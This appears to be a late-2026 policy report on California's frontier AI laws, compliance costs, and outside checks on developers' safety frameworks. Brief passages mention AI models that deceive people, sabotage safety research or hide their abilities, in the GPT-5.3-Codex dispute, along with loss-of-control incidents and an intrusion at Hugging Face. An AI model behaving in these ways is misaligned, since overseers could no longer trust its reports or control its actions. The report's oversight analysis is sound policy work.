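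The estimate relies mainly on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark results into one scale. METR found that Anthropic's scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the factor fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR settled on a factor of about two, and said it would not be surprised by 1.3 or 3.

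Finding the cause of the acceleration required more judgement. According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not responsible. METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration, though other factors had probably mattered more in late 2025. If the pace has doubled, that guess implies that it would have risen only about 20% without AI's extra help.

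The estimate covers tasks with clear answers and may not apply to messier work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) summarised it as Anthropic developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier, without mentioning this limit. A public report under SB 27 would need to state the limit next to the number.

The public also saw much less evidence than METR did. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what they covered. METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss, and said that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Readers can therefore see where the argument is missing evidence,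 but they can't check whether METR interpreted that evidence correctly.

Anthropic's August report shows that a small choice of words can hide a lot. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. Using figures from the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

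The gap between 1.97 and 2 is tiny compared with the uncertainty in any of these estimates. If a law required a company to report only whether it had passed a factor of two, the company could confidently answer "no" when that answer was almost meaningless. The law should require the estimate, its range and the figures behind it.

SB 27's monthly reports would raise the same conflict over secrecy. Details of how a company uses AI in research could help its rivals catch up, and the bill's supporters are partly worried about a race between developers. As with assessments of internal use under SB 53, the state could receive the details in confidence while the public got the totals and the method.

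Monthly reporting suits compute allocation, which computers can add up automatically, but it doesn't suit estimates of how much AI accelerates research. METR's assessment took about 27 weeks of one person's work, and a year of data still left a wide margin of error. One more month of data would barely change the estimate. The state would learn more from a thorough outside assessment once or twice a year, with monthly figures for compute and internal AI use, than from 12 hurried estimates.

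### Doubts about percentage limits

The bill's sponsors are Attorney General Rob Bonta and the advocacy groups Encode and the Secure AI Project. Leonie Kessler, a policy director at the Secure AI Project, told Focal News that the bill was one of the strongest AI safety measures in the country. Lifland and colleagues think it might, "quite optimistically", give an extra year or so for safety research and for agreeing on national and international rules. They expect most of that benefit to come from the limits. They support the reports but, apart from their use in verification, expect them to contribute only a small part of the bill's effect.

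Several people at the companies have also welcomed the bill, according to Mowshowitz, including Jason Wolfe and Leo Gao of OpenAI. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said he hoped Google would support it. Another OpenAI employee, who writes as Roon, supported other parts of the bill but worried about using a fraction of compute as the limit.

There are good reasons for that worry. Under a 30% cap, a company with 100,000 chips could use 30,000 for research. If it bought another 100,000 to serve customers, it could use 60,000 for research, doubling the number without breaking the cap. A company could also offer cheap or free use of its models to increase the share of its computing that counted as serving customers. A rival with equally capable models but few customers would have to cut its research much more. And because algorithms keep improving, the same number of chips produces more progress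 each year, whatever the cap.

Mowshowitz expects opponents to argue that the bill protects the largest companies from competition. He rejects this because the bill restricts only the leading developers and would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. His argument is convincing for small companies, which the bill doesn't restrict, but less so for a developer that has just passed $1 billion in research spending and has little revenue, since a percentage cap would be harder on that developer than on Google.

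A cap on total research compute would avoid most of these problems, but the state would have to decide how much research each company may do, and companies regard their total computing capacity as a commercial secret. A percentage lets the state apply one rule to companies of different sizes. If legislators keep the percentage, Cal OES will still need companies to report their totals confidentially, because research can fall as a share of a company's compute while the amount of research rises.

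## What does compliance cost?

Some duties cost a developer almost nothing because it already has the figures on its computers, while others take months of skilled work. According to published estimates, a company subject to all the duties of SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act would spend a few hundred thousand dollars on paperwork in the first year, less than 0.1% of its revenue. Testing, outside audits and delayed releases can cost far more, but estimates of those costs are scarce and mostly old.

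### Seven kinds of cost

| Kind of cost | What the company pays for or loses | What makes it larger |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours for documents | Writing frameworks, transparency reports and summaries | More models to report on |
| Running evaluations | Researchers, computing and people to attempt the tasks | Longer and harder tasks |
| Outside auditors | Fees, and staff time to answer questions | A shortage of qualified auditors |
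| Legal exposure | Lawyers, and fines if something goes wrong | Vague wording |
| Delay to releases | Sales it would have made | Fixed waiting periods |
| Disclosure of secrets | Part of its lead over rivals | Detailed public reports |
| Duplication across states | Repeated filings and legal checks | Different definitions and deadlines |

Most published estimates cover only the cost in the first row, which is the easiest to count but often not the largest. If a new model would add $120 million a year to a company's profits, releasing it four weeks late would cost about $9 million. SB 53 sets no waiting period, so a developer that finishes its assessments while preparing the launch loses no time. The 20 business days that the EU Code of Practice recommends for evaluators can also overlap with launch preparations.

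The cost to a company of disclosing secrets depends on who receives them. A detail that might save a rival months of work costs the company little if it goes to a regulator in confidence and doesn't leak.

### The Commerce Department's estimate

In September 2024 the US Commerce Department published one of the few official estimates of the compliance burden on frontier developers. Its proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) would have required companies to notify the department every quarter if they planned to train a model with more than 10^26 operations or acquire a very large computing cluster. The department would then have sent them questions about their training plans, security, ownership of model weights and safety test results, which they would have had 30 days to answer.

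The department estimated that the work would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and that between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds. In an American Enterprise Institute article, *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, Rinehart (2025) divided 5,000 by 15 to get 333 hours per company. If the rule had covered only five companies, the same total would have meant 1,000 hours each.

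The estimate covers reporting and almost no measurement, because the rule would have required companies to hand over their test results but not to run any tests. The notice also gives no calculation for the 5,000 hours, although the department had sent companies a compulsory survey that January and could have asked them how long the survey took.

TechNet, the US Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association told the department that its figure was much too low. Rinehart also cites Peko Wan, the head of Pundi X, who estimated $570,000 to $815,500 a year. Her company helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so her estimate probably isn't based on experience of training frontier models.

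### Asking language models for the answer

Rinehart also asked three language models to act as a compliance officer and estimate how many hours compliance would take in the first year. For the Commerce rule, ChatGPT estimated 280, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. From this and two similar tests on Californian rules, he concluded that the models consistently predicted much higher costs than officials did. But for the Commerce rule, only Claude's estimate was far above the official 333 hours. Grok's was 14% higher, and ChatGPT's was lower.

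Even if all three models had given high estimates, the evidence would have been weak. The models had never done the work, and Rinehart had no record of real hours to check the estimates against. The models were also trained on much of the same text, so agreement among them would not amount to three independent estimates.

Official estimates deserve suspicion, but they can be too high as well as too low. Rinehart cites a 2018 review of 200 federal estimates by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies. One estimate was too low by as much as $270 million, and another was too high by more than 12 million hours.

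Errors grow when an analyst builds further estimates on the models' answers. *The Hidden Price Tag of California's AI Oversight Bill* (Rinehart, 2025) used four models to estimate the cost of AB 1018, a bill on automated decisions. Their estimates for one firm over ten years ranged from $620,000 to $8.3 million. Grok listed the staff a firm would need and their pay, which works out to $79.50 an hour, but used $65 to $70 in its totals. When Rinehart multiplied the results across California's businesses, some totals reached trillions of dollars, even with only 5% of firms complying. He acknowledges that these totals certainly exceed the real impact.

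The exercise works better as a checklist. Grok linked its hour estimates to particular requirements in the rules, and Claude included training and technical evaluation, which an official might overlook. A regulator could send such a list to companies and ask for their actual hours. California could ask large developers to state in each quarterly summary under SB 53 how long that summary took to prepare.

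### What 1,140 hours costs

At an assumed $150 an hour, Claude's 1,140 hours would cost $171,000. That is 0.03% of $500 million, the revenue above which SB 53's full duties apply.

*Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic* (Rinehart, 2025) applies the same method to New York's law. The models' estimates ranged from 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and from 280 to 1,600 in each later year. These estimates are based on the bill as it stood in June 2025, before lawmakers dropped the audits and added other reports, so they don't apply to the law that takes effect in January.

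| Estimate for one company's first year | Hours | Cost at $150 an hour | Share of $500 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce rule, official total divided by 15 | 333 | $50,000 | 0.01% |
| Commerce rule, ChatGPT | 280 | $42,000 | 0.01% |
| Commerce rule, Grok | 380 | $57,000 | 0.01% |
| Commerce rule, Claude | 1,140 | $171,000 | 0.03% |
| RAISE Act of June 2025, lowest | 1,070 | $160,500 | 0.03% |
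| RAISE Act of June 2025, highest | 2,810 | $421,500 | 0.08% |

The $171,000 figure excludes the cost of running tests, because the Commerce rule required none. It also excludes audits, fines and delay, and every hour is counted at $150. A senior safety researcher's hour may be worth much more than that to the company, since few people can do the job and the researcher might otherwise be fixing the model.

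For a firm with $5 million in revenue, $171,000 would be 3.4%. A small firm might need fewer hours because it has fewer models, but it would probably have to write a safety framework from scratch and pay outsiders to help. Rinehart found that cybersecurity consultants charged about $148 an hour, nearly three times the wage California's economists had assumed for in-house staff doing similar work.

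SB 53's revenue threshold spares firms with revenue below it most of the compliance work. For a start-up that had spent $140 million on computing to reach 10^26 operations, a compliance cost of $171,000 would be about 0.1% of the computing bill.

Reporting duties also cost the state money. The Assembly Appropriations Committee's August 2025 analysis of SB 53 estimated only the government's costs. California's Department of Justice, which would have received the reports under that version of the bill, expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mainly on eight staff. If five developers each spent $171,000, their total of $855,000 would be less than half the department's ongoing yearly cost. The department's figure includes investigations and enforcement, but it suggests that a government can easily spend more on using reports than companies spend on writing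 them.

### Evaluations and outside auditors

The Future Society's *EU AI Act Compliance Analysis* (2023) is one of the few estimates of compliance costs that include testing. It covers the European Parliament's proposed draft of the AI Act, the strictest version then under negotiation.

| Cost per model | Trained with 10^24 FLOP | Trained with 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Extra internal evaluation | €362,500 | €644,000 |
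| Outside evaluation | €101,000 | €410,000 |
| Documents and quality management | €360,000 | €360,000 |
| Total | €824,000 | €1.4 million |
| Share of the investment in the model | 1.34% | 0.07% |

The cost estimate for internal evaluation assumes five extra staff on San Francisco salaries, working for three months on the smaller model. Each tenfold increase in training compute adds a third to that time. Compliance takes a smaller share of investment as compute increases because the cost of chips grows much faster than the cost of compliance.

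The Future Society wanted stricter rules and used the result to argue for them, but most of its assumptions make compliance look more expensive. The main exception is the investment figure, which includes the full price of buying chips that a company can use again for its next model. If a company instead rented chips for the larger model, at about $140 million, compliance would cost roughly 1% of that amount. The analysis also assumes that the company already has a team testing its models for dangerous behaviour. A company without one would pay more.

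The price of outside evaluation was partly a guess, because universities and nonprofits were doing most of the work and there was no real market. The market is still small. METR took no payment for its 11-week assessment of Anthropic, which would have cost about $165,000 at $150 an hour. The assessment covered only how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Illinois will need paid auditors from 2028, and CSIS notes that the auditors could face penalties for breaking the law. They will probably charge more to cover that risk.

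Testing has also become harder since 2023. Timing skilled people on 30 tasks of 27 hours each, three times per task, would cost about $365,000 at $150 an hour, though several developers could share the results. The Future Society's estimate also predates the Code of Practice, so it leaves out the cost of the Code's incident reports and longer access for evaluators. But even if compliance cost ten times as much as estimated, it would take only 0.7% of the investment in the larger model.

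### Why some laws cost billions

Opponents of AI laws often cite much larger totals, which come mostly from rules that cover thousands of ordinary businesses. Rinehart recounts, for example, that economists put the first-year cost of rules proposed by California's privacy agency at about $3.4 billion in the state's official assessment. That total included $207 million for risk assessments and $835 million for rules on automated decisions.

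For the risk assessments, the economists assumed 120 hours at an average wage of $56.40, or $6,768 per business. They didn't know how many of the 52,326 businesses under the state's privacy act would need one, so they averaged the costs for a quarter, half and all of them. For automated decisions, they assumed 240 to 360 hours of programming per business, relying partly on their own judgement. Rinehart prefers to count every business, which gives $354 million for the risk assessments. That figure is better read as an upper limit, since the duty applies only to businesses whose use of personal data poses a significant risk.

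The dispute over the cost of the EU's AI Act stems from similar uncertainties. The act has detailed rules for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. In 2021 the European Commission estimated that 5% to 15% of AI applications would be high-risk, and that compliance would cost a company about €10,000 at most if it already followed standard business procedures. The *Commission Staff Working Document* (2025) repeats both figures. A company without a quality management system, meaning documented procedures for checking its own work, might have to set one up, which The Future Society estimates would cost about €330,000.

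The estimated total can change a hundredfold depending on how many AI systems are assumed to be high-risk and how many companies are assumed to have a quality management system already. Someone could therefore make the act look cheap or ruinous without misstating any individual cost. Suppose 1,000 companies have one AI system each. If 5% of the systems are high-risk and every company already has a quality management system, the total is 50 × €10,000, or €500,000. If 15% are high-risk and no company has one, the total is 150 × €340,000, or €51 million.

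The Commission wrote in November 2025 that there were still no reliable calculations of what the act costs businesses, because most of it had not taken effect. It surveyed companies that had volunteered to follow parts of the act early and, from 44 replies, estimated that a lack of agreed technical standards would raise the cost of the high-risk rules by about 34%, or €68 million to €204 million a year. The sample is small, but an increase is plausible because companies that can't tell what counts as compliance have to pay lawyers to interpret the rules. That is also a reason to define words such as "adequate" in the Code of Practice.

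A cheap duty on many companies can cost more than an expensive duty on a few. As first passed, the AI Act required companies that use AI to make sure their staff understood it. The Commission estimated that this training duty would cost about 222,750 companies up to €1,000 a year each, or up to €223 million in total. At The Future Society's figure of €1.4 million for a new model, ten frontier developers with one new model each would pay €14 million. The training duty accounted for at least half of the savings the Commission expected from amending the AI Act. The European Commission's *Simpler digital rules to help EU businesses grow* (2025) gives a saving of up to €5 billion by 2029, but that covers a much wider package of digital rules.

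### Do large developers already do the work?

Supporters of SB 53 and the RAISE Act argue that the laws add little cost because large developers already write most of the documents. Assemblymember Alex Bores said the vast majority of AI companies would not need to change much under the RAISE Act. CSIS cites a 2025 comparison by University of Oxford researchers, who found that companies' published frameworks largely matched the safety measures in the EU Code.

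The argument holds for the leading companies' documents but is weaker for testing. CSIS also cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 safety index, in which only three of seven companies reported substantial tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Another group, SaferAI, gave the best company's risk management a score of only 34%. A company that has published a framework but barely tests its models could face large new costs if a law required proper testing. Those costs are a poor argument against the law, because they fall on the companies whose behaviour it is meant to change.

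Making a voluntary document compulsory also adds legal costs. Once a broken promise can bring a fine, a company's lawyers will want to check every promise, and they may advise the company to make fewer. Unless the law specifies what the documents must contain, companies can end up spending more on them while the public learns less than it did from the voluntary reports.

### The cost of fifty state laws

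The burden of differing state laws depends on how much work a company can reuse. Suppose complying with the first state's law takes 1,140 hours a year, and each further state adds 10% of that for separate filings and legal checks. Fifty states would take 6,726 hours, or about $1 million at $150 an hour. If the company had to start again in each state, it would need 57,000 hours, or about $8.6 million. That is 1.7% of $500 million in revenue, compared with 0.2% if it could reuse its work.

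So far the state laws are largely similar. Only three states have enacted one, and New York rewrote much of its law to match California's. Morrison Foerster advises developers to check whether their existing frameworks already meet New York's requirements. CSIS finds that state bills tend to become more alike as they advance. The Massachusetts bill uses the same compute and revenue thresholds as California's law. Michigan's bill uses a spending threshold instead and would require outside audits.

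The remaining differences still create work. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* calls New York's law "another unique state standard", citing its 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. A company can handle different deadlines by meeting the shortest one everywhere, but it must prepare New York's statement of ownership and contacts separately because California doesn't require one. Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* indicates that New York also wants developers to help pay for administering these statements.

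Developers would spend more if states used different definitions than if they only used different forms. If one state counted only successful intrusions as incidents and another also counted attempts, a developer might need to monitor its models differently and train staff to apply both rules. Fifty small differences of this kind could cost more than the 10% in the example.

A single federal law would remove the duplication, but it wouldn't necessarily be cheaper. The draft Great American AI Act would require an outside assessment every six months. Two thorough assessments a year could easily cost a developer more than it saved by filing one set of forms instead of three. Companies that ask Congress to override state laws because of their cost therefore have a case that depends on what the federal law would require.

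### Will AI make compliance cheap?

*Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI* argues that progress in AI will itself reduce the cost of regulating AI. It predicts that AI agents will run safety tests, search for security flaws, file transparency reports, keep up with changes in the law and correspond with regulators, though some work would remain, such as guarding a data centre or having people probe a model for weaknesses. AI also can't shorten a waiting period fixed by law, such as the paper's hypothetical six-month wait before developers may distribute the weights of their most advanced models.

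The savings depend on how much of the work AI can speed up. If it made half of the 1,140 hours of work ten times faster, the total would fall to 627 hours, a saving of 45%. A hundredfold speedup of the same half would reduce the total only to about 576 hours, because people would still spend 570 hours on the rest. Much of that time would go to deciding what a test result means and whether the company should stand behind the report.

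AI is therefore likely to reduce the cost of writing documents sooner than the cost of making judgements. A developer could save money by having its own model assess the next one, but the regulator would then have to ask whether the two models shared blind spots. Reports may also get longer as they become cheaper to write, which would shift some of the cost to the officials who read them, unless they use AI too.

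The paper proposes that some laws take effect only once AI can do most of the compliance work. Its example is a law against exporting the weights of models that make it much easier to engineer a pathogen. The law would take effect only after the Secretary of Commerce found that an automated tool could identify such models at a cost of at most $10,000 each. The tool would also have to correctly classify at least 99% of safe models and at least 99% of dangerous ones.

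This would protect small firms better than a revenue threshold does, because it limits the cost for everyone. But the paper admits that the danger might arrive before the tool. The accuracy test makes that more likely. To show with 95% confidence that a tool misses fewer than 1% of dangerous models, testers would need to try it on about 300 of them without a miss, and nobody has 300 models known to be that dangerous. A secretary who opposed the law could use the missing evidence to delay the duties for years. Legislators could avoid this by setting a fixed start date for the largest developers, which can afford to test by hand, and making only smaller firms' duties wait for the tool.

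## Have developers complied, and can outsiders check their reports?

The leading developers have largely met the duty that is easiest to check, which is to publish the safety frameworks that SB 53 requires. Outsiders know much less about whether companies follow those frameworks, because most of the evidence is inside the companies and SB 53 doesn't provide for outside inspections. Several plans from late 2026 would, but they differ on whether the company or the state chooses the inspectors.

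### What developers have published

Twelve developers have published safety frameworks, many before any law required it. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) collects the public versions and compares each revision with the developer's own account of what changed. SB 53 now requires a published justification for each material change, so these accounts are a good test of how much readers can learn from such justifications.

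Zhu counted a change as material if it altered, for example, a danger threshold, the strength of a promise or who had to act on it. Eight of the revisions came with an account of the changes. Those eight contained 392 material changes, and the accounts failed to identify 64% of them clearly enough for a reader to know which commitment had changed and in which direction. For 30% of the changes, the accounts didn't even mention the general kind of commitment involved.

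The table shows the revisions that developers published after SB 53 took effect.

| Revision | Material changes | Commitments weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | Changes the account did not clearly identify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, version 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 56 | 58 |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 6 | 13 |
| Meta, version 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 11 | 54 |
| Microsoft, first version to 2026 version | 21 | 9 | 18 |
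| Naver, 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 11 | 17 |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | 24 | No account published |

For the five 2026 revisions that came with an account of the changes, the accounts left out 67% of the changes, compared with 60% for three earlier revisions. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made the accounts worse, but there is no sign that it improved them. Across all eight, the accounts left out 70% of the weakened commitments and 52% of the strengthened ones. Zhu draws no conclusion about motive. The exact percentages are uncertain because Claude models did the first round of coding and all the reliability checks, and no person apart from Zhu coded the changes independently.

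A vague account can hide a change that matters to a regulator. Google DeepMind once set a threshold for automated research at progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". A later version dropped the number and the dates and referred only to "historical rates". The company's announcement nevertheless described its capability levels as "sharpened". An auditor could have used data to check whether the old threshold had been met, but the new one leaves much more to the company's judgement.

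xAI's June revision raises a plainer legal question. If it was a material modification and the act covers xAI as a large developer, xAI had to publish a justification, and Zhu found no account of any kind. Zhu doesn't allege a breach, and the act doesn't define "material modification".

Legislators could fix most of this by requiring a redline, a copy of the framework with every change marked, which software can produce in seconds. Anthropic already publishes redlines for most of its revisions, but not for version 3.0, the largest. When Zhu traced one of the redlined revisions in full, the redline showed all five material changes, while Anthropic's written summaries clearly identified only three. However, a redline doesn't show which changes are important.

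Outsiders also need access to old versions of a developer's framework to check how it has changed. Anthropic's separate compliance framework has a changelog covering four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has withdrawn the first three, so readers can't check the changes it describes.

The act also lets developers redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Redactions can change a reader's conclusion. METR thought less of Anthropic's monitoring after seeing examples that the company had withheld from the public.

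A developer can publish a document under AB 2013, a separate California law, and still disclose little. The law requires developers to describe the data they used to train their models. According to *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all posted documents, which vary in detail. OpenAI's includes the sentence "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube.

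The public can see less in the EU, where signatories of the Code of Practice send their frameworks and updates to the AI Office. Most leading developers signed in 2025, but Meta refused and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security. The Code asks for a changelog stating how and why a framework changed. Zhu points out that the AI Office receives each update within five business days, so it could already measure how many changes each signatory's changelog leaves out.

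### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The first prominent allegation that a company had broken SB 53 came within six weeks of the act taking effect. In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, its first model to reach the "high" risk level for cybersecurity in the company's framework. At that level, the framework called for safeguards against a model that deceives people, sabotages safety research or hides its abilities. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had released the model without those safeguards (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*).

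OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. It read the framework as requiring the safeguards only if a model with high cyber risk could also work on its own for long periods, and it believed GPT-5.3-Codex could not do so. The company conceded that the wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the safety report released with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which co-sponsored SB 53, replied that the wording didn't look ambiguous to him.

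Anyone can read the framework and judge whose interpretation is better, but outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's claim about the model itself. The company had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests and the judgement of its own experts. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for autonomous work. An auditor with access to the test results could at least have reported how strongly they supported OpenAI's claim, but legislators had removed independent audits from SB 53 before it passed.

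OpenAI's defence matters beyond this one model because the duty to follow a framework is much weaker if a developer can settle an ambiguity in its own favour on the day of release. The state could require developers to publish how they interpret an ambiguous passage before they rely on that interpretation.

The California Attorney General's office told Nolan that it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No fine under SB 53 seems to have become public by early December 2026. The office may still have found violations, but the lack of public fines gives developers little idea of how strictly the state will read their frameworks.

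Officials in states without a frontier AI law have acted more openly. On 3 August, the attorneys general of fifteen states, including Texas, Florida and Pennsylvania, wrote to OpenAI about the Hugging Face intrusion. In the letter, published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), they told the company to preserve its records and cited possible violations of consumer-protection and data-privacy laws. They also asked OpenAI to stop its internal tests of advanced hacking until it showed it could run them safely. Preserving the records makes it possible for outsiders to check them later. Stopping the tests would have prevented another such accident, but OpenAI and its regulators would also have known less about what its next model could do.

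### New York City's missing audits

New York City has more experience than California in requiring companies to publish the results of outside checks on AI. Its Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, covers automated tools that employers use to screen candidates for hiring or promotion. An independent auditor must test each tool for bias every year, and the employer must post a summary of the results.

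The law has a clear measure, the impact ratio, which divides a tool's selection rate for one group by its highest rate for any group. If the tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.75.

*Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports on a search for these documents by student investigators, covering 391 employers. They found audit reports from only 18 employers, or about 5%, and 13 employers with notices telling applicants about the tools.

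These numbers don't prove widespread disobedience. The law applies only if a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgement, and each employer decides whether its own tool does. An employer with no posted audit might use no such tool, might have decided that its recruiters have enough discretion to put the tool outside the law, or might be breaking the law. Wright and colleagues called the absence of a posted audit "null compliance" because an outsider can't tell these cases apart. An employer with a poor impact ratio also has a reason to decide that the law doesn't cover its tool, since publishing the ratio could help someone sue for discrimination.

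In December 2025, New York State's Comptroller published an audit of how the city was enforcing the law. The responsible city department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases.

There should be less doubt about who SB 53 covers, since a developer can count its compute and revenue. But the law leaves developers similar room for judgement elsewhere. They decide whether an incident counts as a critical safety incident, and OpenAI decided which safeguards its framework required for GPT-5.3-Codex. New York's experience also suggests that the quality of an official check depends on who carries it out, since two public bodies looked at the same companies and reported very different results.

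### What an outside check needs

Evaluators need access to more than the finished model. They can send it questions to learn how it answers those questions, but they need logs and interviews with staff to find out whether the company's monitoring worked last month or whether managers ignored a warning. *Position* (2026) argues that tests of model behaviour cannot verify the safety claims that governments now want developers to prove.

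Reading the logs is a large task. The attorneys general's letter quotes press reports that OpenAI's tests generate so much data that employees sometimes struggle to keep up. Outside evaluators therefore use AI to help. According to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026), METR used about $400,000 worth of AI computing in its investigation of the Hugging Face incident. At $150 an hour, the staff time for METR's 11 weeks inside Anthropic would have cost less than half that.

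OpenAI supplied the credits for free, and METR used them to run a model from the same family as one involved in the attack. Such a model might miss the behaviour investigators were looking for. Evaluators could reduce this risk by running another company's model on a sample of the logs, though the company under investigation would have to let a competitor's model process them.

Evaluators also find it hard to stay independent when a company can decide whether to invite them back. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1, told CalMatters that evaluators had said to her, "We have to be careful, because we want them to let us back in" (Lost Coast Outpost, 2026, *‘Evaluators’ Are Supposed to Keep AI From Killing Us All. No Pressure*, a reprint of CalMatters's October article). Having a public body assign the evaluators would remove most of this pressure, but not all of it, because an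 evaluator may hope to work for the company one day.

People often move between AI developers and the organizations that study or oversee them. The Carnegie Endowment's November report on SB 53, by Ziosi and colleagues, lists one author who now works at Anthropic and another now at Cal OES. A member of its advisory group has since joined OpenAI. These moves don't mean their advice was biased, but a strict rule against recent industry ties would exclude many of the people who understand the technology best.

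*California SB 53* (2025) sets no legal standard for outsiders to judge whether a developer's frameworks and tests are good enough. Lawmakers called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" in the act's legislative findings, but the act leaves the frameworks and tests to each developer.

In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose that developers report on the capabilities of the models they use internally, how staff use them, the safeguards in place and who oversees them. Cal OES could use these topics to create a form for the quarterly summaries without waiting for agreement on how much risk is acceptable.

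California also passed two laws in 2026 about who may carry out checks. AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors. According to a 2025 California Senate analysis, the bill's rules applied only to audits required by another state law. SB 53 requires no audits, so if the final law kept that limit, the registry will at first matter more for the child-safety audits in Adam's Law. The bill also required auditors to follow generally accepted best practices, which gives them little guidance where none exist.

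Under SB 813, the state approves independent verification organisations that can assess AI risks. An earlier version would have set separate standards for meeting legal requirements and for going well beyond them, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. The distinction is useful because a company can obey a weak law and still run serious risks. According to CalMatters's June 2026 digest of the bill, the state has until January 2028 to set up the system, with working groups to help identify standards.

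### Are there enough evaluators?

CalMatters reported that governments were increasingly relying on evaluators, but counts of the people who could do the work are hard to find. More than 200 AI researchers and evaluators signed a letter in September supporting standards for independent evaluation. Many may have other jobs or lack the skills for a full inspection, so the signatures are better evidence of interest than of how many evaluators are available.

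METR's assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research took about 27 weeks of one person's work. As a rough estimate, if a full check of a developer covered four questions of that size and took place twice a year, checking five developers would take 27 × 4 × 2 × 5 = 1,080 weeks of work a year, or about 23 full-time evaluators. Checking twenty developers would take about 94.

There are probably enough people for the five, if governments and companies pay them well and don't all hire at once. Finding enough for twenty would be much harder. Several programmes will also compete for the same people. The EU appointed 60 independent experts in June 2026, six American companies have promised to hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and Illinois's yearly audits begin in January 2028. Lawmakers can reduce the shortage by requiring full checks only at the developers with the most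 capable models.

### AB 1 and the White House accord

By November 2026, California's government was recommending stronger checks than the ones legislators had removed from SB 53 fourteen months earlier. The state's Government Operations Agency wrote *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond* with advice from four outside experts and the Governor's Office of Emergency Services. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), the agency recommends that the state set baseline safety standards and require independent testing throughout a model's training, development and use. It also recommends wider incident reporting and a power to order the immediate shutdown of a dangerous model.

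The Carnegie report is more supportive of the existing approach. Ziosi and colleagues call SB 53 a critical first step and focus on how to make it work, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. The main disagreement is over who should write the rules. The state's report would have the government set a minimum instead of leaving companies to design their own practices.

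AB 1 would put much of the state's report into law. Mowshowitz says it goes further in some places, and he supports it, expecting legislators to fix its technical problems. According to the summary in Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), developers would have to assess frontier models for catastrophic risk both before using them internally and before releasing them. The state would also assign embedded evaluators to companies that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development.

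The bill would widen incident reporting to include loss-of-control incidents like those of summer 2026. Developers would have 24 hours to report them, or one hour if lives were at imminent risk, which is enough time for a phone call but not for an investigation. Cal OES could also order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release, according to Newsweek. An evaluator who found a serious danger could then tell an official with the power to act on it.

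The federal plan relies on voluntary commitments that companies made in September 2026, when they signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

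| Plan | Who chooses the evaluators | Legal force | Main dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AB 1 | The state | Binding if it passes | Introduced 7 December 2026 |
| White House accord | The companies | Voluntary | Auditors by 31 December 2026, standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Illinois law | The companies | Binding | First audits from January 2028 |
| SB 813 | The state approves organisations | Binding on the state | System due by January 2028 |

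The accord's main advantage is that its auditors could start work a year before Illinois requires any. But the companies will hire them a month before the standards are due, so they may pick a firm without knowing what it will have to check. Standards for internal controls may also cover only procedures. An auditor could confirm that a company has a safety team, a reporting line and a signed policy without learning whether its models are dangerous. A company that missed a deadline would break its promise but face no fine.

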